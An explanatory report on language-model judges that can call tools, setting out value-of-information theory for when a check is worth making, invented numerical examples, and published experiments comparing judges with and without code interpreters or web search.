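# When language-model judges skip available checks or call tools needlessly

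## How a judge with tools reaches a verdict, and two ways it can go wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to text, and developers now often use one such model, called a judge, to grade what another has written. The judge receives a task, one or more responses and usually some grading instructions, and it returns a score, a ranking, or a pass or fail. Some judges can also make tool calls, which means they send a request to an outside program, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine, and read the result before giving a verdict. A judge with tools can go wrong in two new ways. It may rely on its impression when an available check would have settled the matter, or it may make calls that had no prospect of improving the verdict.

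### What judges are for

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for judges. In the later stages of training, a judge's preferences between responses supply the model's reward. When a model is in use, a judge can pick the best of several candidate answers. In evaluation, judges compare models without human graders.

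Model judges are appealing largely because they can grade a large volume of work. Human grading is slow and expensive, and graders disagree with one another. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems as most troublesome when grading has to run continuously. Some work is also too long for anyone to read in full, such as the log of an agent (a model that acts over many steps in a computer environment), so people supervise it through a judge. The survey warns that if the verdicts are used as rewards, training can reinforce the judge's systematic errors.

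Verdicts come in three formats. A pointwise judge scores a single response, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge picks the best of three or more. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) links the pairwise format to automatic model evaluation and to learning from AI feedback. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) finds pointwise scoring more important where the absolute grade matters, as in marking students' work against a rubric.

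The judging format affects which checks are worth making. If two essays both exceed a required word count, counting the words cannot help a pairwise judge choose between them. A pointwise judge, which grades each essay alone, still has to check whether it is long enough.

### One judgment, step by step

Suppose a judge is evaluating a patch to a faulty program. It begins by reading the patch. You et al. write the verdict of a judge without tools as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being evaluated and C is the context supplied with it, such as a rubric or a reference answer. Such a judge can rely only on x, C and what it learned in training. Here x contains the text of the patch, but neither x nor C may show whether the patched program passes its tests.

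A judge with tools must decide whether to use them. In their prompt, Xu and colleagues tell the judge that it "may use Python code" and recommend this for counting words or letters, verifying calculations and running test cases. The model writes out some reasoning and then either starts a block of code or gives its verdict, with no separate step for the decision.

If it writes code, the interpreter runs it and adds the output to the text the judge has in front of it. Xu and colleagues describe round k of this loop as

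(rₖ, cₖ) ~ J(x ⊕ sₖ₋₁),  oₖ = I(cₖ),  sₖ = sₖ₋₁ ⊕ rₖ ⊕ cₖ ⊕ oₖ

Here x is the task prompt, rₖ is a stretch of reasoning, cₖ is the code, I is the interpreter, oₖ is its output, and ⊕ concatenates text. The record s holds all earlier rounds, so each new step can depend on every result so far. The trace of a run is this record plus the verdict, and researchers have to read it to find out whether the judge actually checked something.

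The judge also has to interpret the result. A failed test may point to a bad patch or a badly written test, and a search engine may return a page that is itself wrong. The judge then decides whether it has seen enough to give its verdict or needs to make another call. Some models handle this badly. Xu and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes scored lower as a judge once it had tools, because it made too many calls, reached the turn limit and in some cases never finished properly.

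### A letter count, with code and by eye

Xu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small example from IFEval, a benchmark that *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced to test whether models do what a prompt asks. The task is to write a letter to a friend who has recently moved away, in English and entirely in capitals, using the letter "o" at least 40 times. Response A is all in capitals, but Response B has "remember" in lower case in the middle.

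The judge with tools, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, lists two requirements to test and writes a few lines of Python. The program counts the capital O's in each response, then compares the response with an all-capitals copy of itself. It finds 58 in A and 60 in B, and only A matches its copy, so the judge picks A. The count ignores any lower-case "o" in B, but that makes no difference here because both responses already have well over 40 capital O's.

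Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, judged the same pair without tools and tried to count the O's line by line. It counted one "O" in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. Its totals were 23 for A and 20 for B, so it failed both responses on a requirement that both had met. It passed both on capitals. It then said that B had more O's than A, even though it gave the counts as 20 and 23 in the same sentence. It added that B was more detailed and picked B.

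The model's counting errors are more noticeable, but its mistake about capitals caused the wrong verdict. If it had noticed the lower-case word, then even with its bad counts it would have failed both responses on the letter "o" and only B on capitals, so A would have won.

Qwen3-8B had no Python interpreter to call, so it did not skip an available check. Skipping one would require a judge that had Python available but counted without it. The case shows only that judging from impression can lead to mistakes. The example was also picked for illustration, and the two judges differ in more than the tool, since TIR-Judge-Zero is Qwen3-8B after further training in judging with code.

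### Skipped checks and needless calls

Here, a check is a tool call or a short series of calls that tests a claim the verdict depends on. It is decisive if its result would settle the claim for any competent reader, as the comparison with a capitalised copy does. Whether a check is worth making depends on how much it is expected to improve the verdict and on the resources it uses, a trade-off that decision theory can state exactly. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the check is worth making and whether the judge makes it.

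| | The judge makes the call | The judge makes no call |
|---|---|---|
| The check is worth making | Useful check | Skipped check |
| The check is not worth making | Needless call | Call rightly left out |

A judge skips a check when it gives a verdict without making an available check that was worth making. A tool call is needless when there was no reason to expect it to improve the verdict.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, draw a similar contrast between what a model should do and what it does. They studied models that answer questions and do arithmetic, not judges, but two of their definitions carry over. A case has need if the model's result without the tool falls below an acceptable standard. The utility of the tool is the difference it makes:

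Δ = (score with the tool) − (score without it)

For a judge whose verdict is simply right or wrong, Δ is 1 if the tool turns a wrong verdict into a right one, 0 if it doesn't change whether the verdict is right, and −1 if it turns a right verdict into a wrong one, for example by bringing up a misleading page in a search. A judge that would be right without the tool cannot gain accuracy from the call. Even a judge that needs help may not gain any, because it may be wrong about something that none of its tools can check.

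Computing Δ requires running the case both with and without the call, so it is available only in hindsight. Wu and colleagues treat the policy of calling whenever Δ is positive as an upper bound that no working system could follow. The table instead concerns whether a call was sensible given what the judge knew beforehand. A pairwise judge that skips a check and guesses will still be right about half the time, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the check was unnecessary. Similarly, a call that only confirms the judge's first view may have been worthwhile if the judge had weak grounds for that view.

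A judge that skips a check usually relies on something easier to see. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, describe how a human or machine grader comparing two long factual answers can miss a single false statement and choose based on writing style instead. Because good prose is some evidence of a good answer, a judge that does this often still picks the better one.

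Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of needless call in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, though their study, too, was of models solving problems rather than judging. A call is redundant if the model could reliably answer without it, as when it runs Python to check that 7 is greater than 5. Counting the same letters a second time is also redundant, because it adds no information. A call is irrelevant if the tool cannot help with the question, as when a judge runs a word-frequency script to find out whether a condolence letter is sincere. Zeng and colleagues attribute irrelevant calls to the model overestimating what the tool can do.

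Whether a call is needless depends on the judge. A small model that cannot multiply reliably needs the calculator for a calculation that a larger model gets right every time. A call that leaves the verdict unchanged can still be useful because it puts evidence into the trace, where a person can inspect it, and You and colleagues count verdicts grounded in traceable evidence among the advantages of judges that check. This report still classes such a call as needless, because its definition concerns only the verdict.

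### How far a tool can settle a claim

Checkability is the extent to which the available tools can settle a claim. For example, a judge might need to know whether a response contains at least 40 O's, whether it gives the right date for an event last spring, and whether its tone is warm.

A few lines of code can determine the count exactly. IFEval consists entirely of requirements like this. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* describes 25 kinds of "verifiable instructions", such as a word limit or a required output format, across 541 prompts. A simple deterministic program can check compliance with each instruction.

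The date also has a right answer, but the event may be too recent to appear in the judge's training data. A search will probably find the date. The judge must then decide whether the page is reliable and whether it concerns the same event, and it can be wrong about either. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their fact-checking tool, which relies on the language model to assess the search results and does not otherwise verify what the web pages contain.

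No tool can settle whether the tone is right. A search could find advice on writing warmly, and a second model could produce another judgment, but a competent reader could still disagree with either. *The Stability Trap* (2026) uses the term "syntactic objectivity" for matters of form such as word counts, "semantic objectivity" for factual adherence, and "subjective instructions" for tone and style.

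A judge may be unable to check a claim even when the claim has a definite answer. *The Stability Trap* gives the example of a conditional instruction, "if X, do Y". When Y is missing from the response, the judge cannot tell whether the model ignored the instruction or correctly saw that X was false, unless it can look up X outside the text. If the judge has access to the customer database, it can check the claim. Whether a claim is checkable therefore depends on both the claim and the judge's tools, so failing to look up a date does not count as a skipped check when the judge has only a Python interpreter.

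### Who decides whether to check

A designer can use a fixed procedure that runs the same checks on every case or every claim, instead of letting the judge decide when to call a tool. This is compulsory checking. The procedure cannot skip any of its checks, but it also runs them when the answer is already obvious.

A router decides case by case, before judging starts, which tools to use, if any. In the router that Findeis and colleagues built, a language model answers a few set questions about each response, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. The answers determine which of three tools to run, a fact-checker, a code runner or an arithmetic checker. A model then reads the tools' output and chooses between the two responses. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge without tools decides the case. If tools seem useful for only one of the two responses, the system skips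 them with 50% probability and uses the ordinary judge. When the fact-checker runs, it splits the response into single statements and searches the web for every one, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

With a trigger, the judge works without tools by default, and a check starts only when some measured quantity, usually the judge's uncertainty, crosses a threshold. This avoids needless checks if the judge is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. But a judge that is confidently wrong never sets off the trigger. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave no sign of doubt about its 23 O's.

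Under discretionary checking, the judge decides whether to use a tool, so every skipped check or needless call results from its own decision. TIR-Judge, for example, works under a prompt that allows code but doesn't require it.

You and colleagues sort existing systems along a related line, by how a tool comes to be selected, and distinguish four kinds in order of increasing adaptiveness:

- Fixed-rule selection goes by a predefined feature of the case, such as its subject or the type of answer. VerifiAgent, for example, picks its check according to the type of reasoning involved.
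- Evidence-triggered selection keeps to the supplied text until the support for a verdict looks thin, and then searches. OpenReward and TALE work this way.
- In observation-guided selection, the result of one call shapes the next. A judge of a coding agent's work might read an error message and open the file that it names.
- Active probing creates evidence that did not exist before. The judge writes a new test for a program, or clicks through an application to see whether it behaves as claimed.

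The four kinds do not correspond exactly to who decides. A router usually counts as fixed-rule selection, though the one Findeis and colleagues built uses a language model to apply the rule. A designer can also write a fixed rule that reacts to results, such as "if the first search finds nothing, search again", and You and colleagues count that as control by observation even though the judge does not make the decision.

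With active probing, a judge that can write its own tests can always write another. You et al. see the difficulty as choosing probes that reduce uncertainty in the judgment rather than just lengthen the trace.

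## Theory: when a check is worth making

A judge that can always write another test has to decide whether the next one is worth running. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out the general form of this decision. Their central result is that a check has value only if at least one possible result would change the verdict.

### The value of information

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the evidence to one based only on who the jockey is. If a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both numbers are equally correct. I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before acting. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished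 note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

Good's proof carries over easily to a judge that can pass or fail a response. Without a check, the judge has to choose the verdict that is best on average over everything that might be true. With a free check, it sees the result first and can choose the best verdict for that result. Let f(j, k) be the expected worth of verdict j when the check gives result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

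Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected worth of choosing a verdict after the check, and the right side is the expected worth of choosing one before it. The left side cannot be smaller, because a judge that has seen the result can still give the verdict it would have given without it. If the same verdict is best whatever the result, the two sides are equal and the check is worth nothing.

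A result can therefore be informative and still be useless. In an example that Torsell quotes from Hosiasson, someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. A closer look shows a mark on the back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards. The mark lowers the probability, but in an even-money bet it is still better to bet against a court card.

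Nearly every check uses resources, which have to be weighed against the expected gain. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with images and text, applies this rule to tool calls. It says an agent should look for outside evidence only when the expected improvement outweighs the resources needed to get it. The paper credits the idea to Ronald Howard. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint his paper "Information Value Theory" in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

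### One claim and one tool

Suppose a verdict depends on a single claim, such as whether a response gives the right date. The judge assigns probability p to the claim being true. The tool reports "true" or "false" and is right with probability a, regardless of whether the claim is true and whether the judge would have been right without the tool. Assume for now that the judge's estimate of a is correct, that a is at least one half, and that both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad.

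Without the tool, the judge sides with the more probable answer and is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), which is its confidence. With the tool there are four possibilities. These are their probabilities for a tool with a = 0.95 and two different judges:

| | p = 0.7 | p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, tool reports "true" | 0.665 | 0.9215 |
| Claim true, tool reports "false" | 0.035 | 0.0485 |
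| Claim false, tool reports "true" | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| Claim false, tool reports "false" | 0.285 | 0.0285 |

At p = 0.7, a report of "false" should change the judge's mind, since the claim is then much more likely to be false (0.285) than true (0.035). A report of "true" confirms what the judge already thought. With the tool, the judge is right with probability 0.665 + 0.285 = 0.95, compared with 0.70 without it, so the expected gain is 0.25.

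At p = 0.97, the claim is more likely to be true than false even after the tool reports "false" (joint probabilities of 0.0485 and 0.0285). The judge should therefore keep its verdict whatever the tool reports, and the gain from checking is 0. If the judge follows the tool instead, its accuracy falls from 97% to 95%.

More generally, when the judge leans towards "true", a report of "false" should change the verdict if (1 − p)a > p(1 − a), which simplifies to a > p. The judge then agrees with the tool in every case and is right with probability a. If a is no greater than p, the judge keeps its own view and is right with probability p. The same reasoning applies when it leans towards "false", so

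expected gain in accuracy = max(0, a − max(p, 1 − p))

The call is worthwhile if this gain exceeds the cost c, measured in the same units. For example, if a wrong verdict does $2 of damage and a search costs one cent, c is 0.005. The judge should therefore call the tool when its confidence is below a − c, and a designer should set a trigger's threshold at the same value. Even with a perfect tool, the gain is at most 1 − max(p, 1 − p), the judge's chance of being wrong without the tool.

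### Overconfidence and claims that no tool can settle

The judge has to rely on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose it gives 0.97 to claims it gets right only 70% of the time. It calculates a gain of 0, skips the check and misses an improvement of 0.25. A judge wrongly skips a check in this way whenever its confidence is above a − c but its real accuracy is below.

Forcing this judge to check may not help. If it weighs the result by its own probabilities, a report of "false" lowers p only from 0.97 to 0.63, so its verdict doesn't change. A designer who wants compulsory checks to correct an overconfident judge also has to give the results more weight than the judge would.

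An underconfident judge makes the opposite mistake. If it is right 97% of the time but puts its confidence at 0.7, it makes a needless call. It then trusts the tool whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy drops to 95%.

Low checkability means that a is close to 0.5. With a Python script, a is close to 1 for counting letters but close to 0.5 for judging tone. Confidence in a yes-or-no claim cannot fall below 0.5, so the gain cannot exceed a − 0.5. If a = 0.55, a call adds at most 0.05, and it adds that much only when the judge would otherwise be guessing.

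A tool may also fail to return anything useful. If a search finds a relevant page with probability s, regardless of whether the claim is true, the expected gain is s times the gain from the formula. For a judge at p = 0.7 and a search that finds a relevant page 40% of the time and is 95% accurate when it does, the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

### An invented set of 100 claims

A judge usually has to assess different kinds of claims. The numbers below are invented to show how the two errors trade off. For matters of taste, "right" means agreeing with most human readers, and the example assumes that irrelevant tool output sometimes leads the judge to disagree with them.

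| Kind of claim | Number | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Right without the tool | Right with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual claims | 40 | 70% | 95% | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| Easy factual claims | 30 | 97% | 95% | 29.1 | 28.5 |
| Matters of taste | 30 | 75% | 70% | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| All claims | 100 | | | 79.6 | 87.5 |

A judge that never calls the tool gets 79.6 claims right on average, and one that always calls it gets 87.5. The best policy is to call it only for the 40 hard factual claims, which gets 38.0 + 29.1 + 22.5 = 89.6 right.

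So compulsory checking, despite 60 needless calls, comes within 2.1 claims of the ideal. A judge that chooses for itself can do better, but it doesn't have much room for error. Suppose it makes no needless calls but skips a fraction m of the 40 worthwhile checks. Each skipped check costs 0.25 of a right verdict, so it gets 89.6 − 10m right. It beats compulsory checking only if

89.6 − 10m > 87.5, which means m < 0.21

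The judge can skip 8 of the 40 checks and still come out slightly ahead (87.6), but if it skips 9, it falls behind (87.35). If it also makes a third of the needless calls, spread evenly over the easy claims and the matters of taste, it can skip only 14% of the worthwhile checks before falling behind.

In this example, a needless call reduces the number of right verdicts by 0.035 on average, and a skipped check reduces it by about seven times as much. That ratio depends on the invented numbers. In general, the break-even is the accuracy lost to needless calls under compulsory checking, divided by the accuracy gained from worthwhile checks (here 2.1 / 10). If tool output never swayed the judge on matters of taste, the break-even would fall from 21% to 6%. If the judge also overruled the tool whenever it was wrong on the easy claims, needless calls would not reduce accuracy, and compulsory checking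 would match the ideal 89.6.

A penalty for each call favors the judge that chooses when to check. If each call deducts 0.01 of a correct verdict, compulsory checking is penalized for 100 calls and the selective judge for at most 40, so the break-even rises from 21% to about 28%. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, it is about 64%. When the penalty is small, the case for letting the judge decide therefore depends mainly on how much needless calls harm its verdicts.

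### Need, utility and affordability

The formula uses probabilities that nobody can observe directly. A single run doesn't reveal the value of a call either, because, as *ToolGate* points out, it shows what happened with the call or without it but never both. Wu and colleagues get around this by putting each case x to the model under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool required, and with the choice left to the model. They scale the scores to run from 0 to 1. If s_NT(x) is the score with no tool, s_AT(x) the score when the model must always use the tool, and τ the lowest acceptable score, their formal definitions of need and utility, and of a third quantity, affordability, are:

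- Need: N*(x) = 1 if s_NT(x) < τ, and 0 otherwise.
- Utility: Δ*(x) = s_AT(x) − s_NT(x).
- Affordability: with a budget of K calls, the best allocation goes to the K cases with the largest positive Δ*(x), and its value is the sum of those gains.

Utility in this sense is an outcome, and the expected gain is its average. For a judge with p = 0.7 that follows a tool with a = 0.95, Δ* is +1 with probability 0.285 and −1 with probability 0.035, so the average is again 0.25. At p = 0.97, the average is 0.0285 − 0.0485 = −0.02.

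Affordability, like utility, is known only in hindsight. In the invented example, a judge does best on the 40 hard claims by checking them all, which gets 38 right. With hindsight, it could call the tool only for the 11 or so claims where the tool corrects an error, and get 39.4 right. So when a model falls short of the hindsight optimum, part of the gap comes from outcomes it couldn't have predicted, not from bad judgment.

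Wu and colleagues also define what the model seems to believe. They ask it whether it needs help, without describing the tool, and treat the answer as its perceived need. They treat a decision to call the tool as a sign that the model expects the call to be useful. For a budget of K calls, they count the first K cases in which the model makes a call, so a model that calls too readily can use up its budget before it reaches the cases where a call matters.

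In the invented example, a judge with a budget of 20 calls gets 5 more verdicts right if it uses them all on hard factual claims. If it instead checks claims in a random order until the budget runs out, it will on average use 8 calls on hard claims, 6 on easy ones and 6 on matters of taste, for a gain of 8 × 0.25 − 6 × 0.02 − 6 × 0.05, or about 1.6.

Need limits utility, because a score of s_NT(x) can improve by at most 1 − s_NT(x). Wu and colleagues argue that utility is harder to predict than need. Need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. In the simple formula, need depends on p, and utility depends on both p and a.

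The small classifiers they trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt, predicted need more reliably than utility, which fits this account. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also trains a linear classifier to predict from a hidden state whether a call is necessary.

One of Wu and colleagues' test questions is a request for a paragraph about "CDA01". A model may well be able to detect that the name is unfamiliar. It has much less information for predicting that a search will return product pages for an electrical component called CDA01-K12, or for judging whether the user meant that component. A calculator is more predictable, though the model still has to work out which calculation it needs and write it in a valid form.

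### When one kind of error is worse

So far a false pass and a false failure have counted equally. That may be reasonable for a pairwise judge choosing between two anonymous answers, but not for a judge deciding whether to let a patch into a payment system. Let p now be the probability that the patch is good, L_P the cost of passing a bad patch and L_F the cost of failing a good one. Passing has an expected cost of (1 − p)L_P and failing has an expected cost of pL_F, so the judge should pass the patch only if

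p > L_P / (L_P + L_F)

If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false failure, the threshold for passing work is 0.9. In the earlier example, with p = 0.97 and a = 0.95, the check was worthless when the two errors were equally bad, because a bad report lowered p only to 0.63 and the judge still passed the work. With the threshold at 0.9, the judge fails the work after the same report, so the check can change the verdict.

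Suppose wrongly failing a good patch counts as a loss of 1 and wrongly passing a bad one as a loss of 9. Passing the patch without a check then has an expected loss of 0.03 × 9 = 0.27. With the check, the judge wrongly passes a bad patch with probability 0.0015 and wrongly fails a good one with probability 0.0485, for an expected loss of 0.0135 + 0.0485 = 0.062. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.208, but it would look harmful in an evaluation that reported only accuracy, because it lowers accuracy from 97% to 95%.

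The relative severity of the two possible errors also affects which cases are most worth checking. When both errors are equally bad, a check helps most at p = 0.5, where the judge rates both verdicts as equally likely to be correct. When the severity ratio is nine to one, a check helps most at p = 0.9, where the judge looks fairly confident but passing and failing have the same expected harm. A rule that triggers checks only when p is near 0.5 would miss these cases.

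### When to stop checking

After each result, the judge can update p and consider whether another check is worthwhile. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* describe this as a choice between acting now and running an experiment first. If the experiment is free and its result might change the decision, running it first is strictly better than acting now.

With equal costs again, suppose a judge starts at p = 0.7 and uses a tool with a = 0.95. If the tool reports "true", p rises to 0.978, and the judge should stop because a second check of the same quality could not change the verdict. If the tool reports "false", the judge should switch to "false" with confidence 0.891. A second, independent check of the same quality would then raise the verdict's expected accuracy by 0.95 − 0.891 = 0.059. Whether to continue therefore depends on the first result, which a fixed number of checks per claim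 ignores.

A judge that considers only the next check can also stop too early. At p = 0.97, a single check with a = 0.95 has no value, because neither result would change the verdict. But if the first check returns "false" and a second, independent check does too, p falls to 0.08 and the verdict should change. The second check is needed only after a first "false", which occurs 7.7% of the time. This plan raises accuracy by about 0.025 and uses 1.08 calls on average, so it is worthwhile if the minimum acceptable accuracy gain per call is below about 0.023. To find such plans, the judge has to work backwards from the last possible check, comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing at each point.

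A second check is worth making only if it adds new evidence. Rerunning the same letter count will reproduce any bug in it, and a second search may find a page that copied its date from the page the first search found.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the tool is equally accurate whether or not the judge is right. In practice they may share errors. A judge that misreads a requirement may write a test that repeats the misreading. Let a_w be the tool's accuracy on claims where the judge is wrong and a_r its accuracy where the judge is right. For a tool whose reports the judge has reason to follow, the expected gain is

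(1 − p)a_w − p(1 − a_r)

The first term is the chance that the tool corrects an error, and the second is the chance that it introduces one. If the result is negative, the judge should ignore the tool and the gain is 0. At p = 0.7, with both accuracies at 0.95, the gain is 0.25 as before. The gain falls to 0.145 if a_w is 0.6, and to 0 if a_w is below about 0.12. A tool's average accuracy on a benchmark can therefore be misleading, because a check corrects a verdict only where the judge would have been wrong.

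Unequal accuracies can also make a check more useful. Some test suites miss half of all bad patches but never fail a good one, so a_w is 0.5 and a_r is 1. Even a judge that is 97% sure of a patch gains 0.015 from running such a suite, because any failure proves the patch is bad. A confident judge may therefore have good reason to run a test that takes little time or compute and never gives false alarms, even if it misses many bad patches.

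The judge also has to know how accurate the tool is. For a single call, an average is enough, because a tool that is equally likely to be 90% or 100% accurate is as good as one known to be 95% accurate. But if a judge at p = 0.7 believes that a tool is 95% accurate when it is really 60% accurate, it will follow the tool and its accuracy will drop from 70% to 60%. Overestimating a tool, which Zeng and colleagues blame for irrelevant calls, can therefore make a verdict less likely to be right as well as waste a call.

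Sometimes a judge doesn't even have a reasonable estimate, as when it searches an unfamiliar part of the web. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) study decisions under ambiguity, where the decision-maker cannot attach precise probabilities to the possibilities. They find that the value of information may then be negative, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity, so Good's guarantee does not extend to these decisions.

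Finally, Good's proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then chooses the best action. A judge that reads a date on a web page has learned for certain only that the page gives that date. If it treats the date itself as certain, it gives the page too much weight. *The Value of Knowledge* discusses Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on evidence that makes a proposition highly probable but not certain, which is closer to the situation of a judge reading search results.

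Tools make mistakes, so even a judge that does everything correctly can change a right verdict to a wrong one after using a tool. But if the two kinds of error are equally bad and access to a tool lowers the judge's average accuracy over a large enough sample, bad luck alone cannot explain the drop. Either the judge misestimated its own reliability or the tool's, or it gave the results the wrong weight, or the calls used up something it needed, such as its limited number of turns.

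## Experiments that give the same judge tools or withhold them

The simplest way to find out whether tools help a judge is to have the same model grade the same cases with and without them. The difference in accuracy is the effect of having tools. It includes the errors that tool calls fix, the correct verdicts they make wrong, and the effects of anything else that changes along with the tools, such as the wording of the prompt.

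A comparison of average scores cannot show whether the judge called the tool at the right times. In the invented set of 100 claims, a judge that calls the tool every time scores almost the same as one that makes no needless calls but skips 8 of the 40 worthwhile checks. If the averages don't differ with and without the tool, the judge may have ignored a useful tool, or it may have used the tool constantly and introduced as many errors as it fixed.

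### A router, three tools and a final decision

Findeis and colleagues compared judges with and without tools on several kinds of task. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024 and which are now several generations old.

Their router, described earlier, chooses among three tools by putting set questions to a model. For the arithmetic checker there is only one question, whether the text involves math that may benefit from careful checking. Each chosen tool runs at most once per response:

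- The fact-checker, adapted from an earlier program called SAFE, rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone, then makes up to three web searches for it by default.
- The code runner passes the response to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write its own unit tests and run them over several steps. Only its last conclusion goes on to the final decision.
- The arithmetic checker uses the same interpreter with instructions specific to math. Findeis and colleagues added it because the general code runner had done poorly on math in early trials.

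After the tools have run, a model writes out its reasoning and makes the final decision. The ordinary judge takes over when the router finds no useful tool, and it also serves as the comparison without tools. Findeis and colleagues tried several ordinary judges. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o just selects the better text. With a longer prompt from the ArenaHard benchmark, it also writes its own answer to compare with the two responses. To save computing, the researchers combined the same tool runs with different ordinary judges. On tasks where the router almost never falls back, these combinations are nearly the same system, so the measured gain depends mostly on how good the ordinary judge was.

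### Long answers, competition code and math

To test fact-checking, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two long answers to each of 100 factual questions. They then added one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, to one answer in each pair without changing the style. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With the ArenaHard prompt, it was right 78% of the time without tools and 80% with them.

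A difference of two points on 100 pairs is too small to distinguish from chance, so the longer prompt helped nearly as much as the web searches. GPT-4o apparently knew enough to notice many of the errors, but it did not look for them when simply asked which text was better. If the researchers had tested only the simple prompt, the tools would have appeared to add 18 points, even though most of that gain was possible without any tool call.

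The results for code are harder to dismiss. Each of the 310 pairs contained a reference solution to a competition problem and an incorrect program written by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than chance. They tended to prefer GPT-4's code, possibly because models favor text that resembles their own. Tools raised the accuracy of GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt from 38% to 72%, and that of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 31% to 71%.

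Part of that gain comes from removing a bias, since guessing at random would have gained 12 of GPT-4o's 34 points. But 72% is also well above chance, and running a program produces evidence that doesn't depend on how the code looks.

For math, the researchers took 116 grade-school word problems that GPT-4o got wrong and paired its answers with the correct ones. The systems with tools chose correctly only about 56% of the time. GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools did better than all of them. One possible reason is the kind of shared error described earlier, in which a model that misreads a problem writes code that repeats the misreading.

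Tools worked much better on RewardMATH, a set of 483 problems that the researchers had not selected for GPT-4o's failures. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 92.8% with the simple prompt and from 87.9% to 92.6% with the ArenaHard prompt. Both versions again reached almost the same accuracy with tools, so the tools added less to the better prompt.

### Simple code, chat and safety

Tools lowered accuracy on simple programming tasks by up to 9 points. GPT-4-class judges were already right on more than 97% of these pairs without tools, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code added noise. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which a judge at p = 0.97 loses accuracy by following a less reliable tool.

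The researchers also tried the system on 1,554 chat and safety pairs from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs for testing judges. The three tools were not designed for most of these pairs. The router fell back on the ordinary judge for 73.9% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 0.2% for competition code, 0.3% for the math problems and 2.2% for the long factual answers. So it rarely withheld tools from the tasks they were built for, but it also ran them on about a quarter of the chat and safety pairs.

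Overall accuracy on the chat and safety pairs fell by at most about 2 points. That figure understates the harm where tools ran, because the system returns the ordinary judge's verdict unchanged whenever it falls back. A 2-point overall drop would mean that accuracy fell by almost 8 points on the 26.1% of cases where the system did not fall back.

Findeis and colleagues examined 30 pairs from this set where the system had used tools and chosen wrongly. In 9 of them it had used an unsuitable tool. For example, when one response refused a dangerous request, the system fact-checked both responses and preferred the more factually correct one over the refusal. The ordinary judge was also wrong on 18 of the 30 pairs, including 6 of the 9 with an unsuitable tool, so using an unsuitable tool could have turned a right verdict into a wrong one in at most 3 pairs. The researchers looked only at failures,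 so their count does not show how often the system used an unsuitable tool and still chose correctly.

A further experiment removed the router and the separate final decision. GPT-4o received a code interpreter and web search and decided for itself when to use them. On the long factual answers, the hard math, the competition code and the RewardBench pairs, it did about as well as it did without tools, or worse. With the ArenaHard prompt, it also often failed to follow the required output format, so no verdict could be extracted.

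The difference is greatest for competition code, where GPT-4o gained 34 points when the router arranged the check but showed no notable gain when it had to arrange its own. Findeis and colleagues had seen similar problems in early prototypes that gave the model more freedom. They do not report how often GPT-4o called its tools, so it may have skipped the checks, or run them and misused the results.

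### Untrained judges with a Python interpreter

Xu and colleagues gave newer models the same freedom. Before turning to judges trained for the purpose, they tested two sizes of Qwen3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, with and without a Python interpreter. These are the percentages of pairs on which the larger Qwen3 and Gemini favored the better response, first without the interpreter and then with it:

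| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, pointwise | Qwen3-8B, pairwise | Gemini 2.5 Flash, pointwise | Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition math) | 64.2 → 72.4 | 80.2 → 85.2 | 79.5 → 86.0 | 85.5 → 87.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 57.4 → 34.0 | 58.4 → 60.8 | 63.9 → 73.5 | 75.0 → 84.0 |
| IFBench (mixed instructions) | 55.9 → 27.1 | 61.3 → 52.5 | 51.6 → 53.0 | 69.3 → 68.5 |
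| CodeJudgeBench (programs) | 54.9 → 45.9 | 60.8 → 54.9 | 53.3 → 47.9 | 66.5 → 66.3 |
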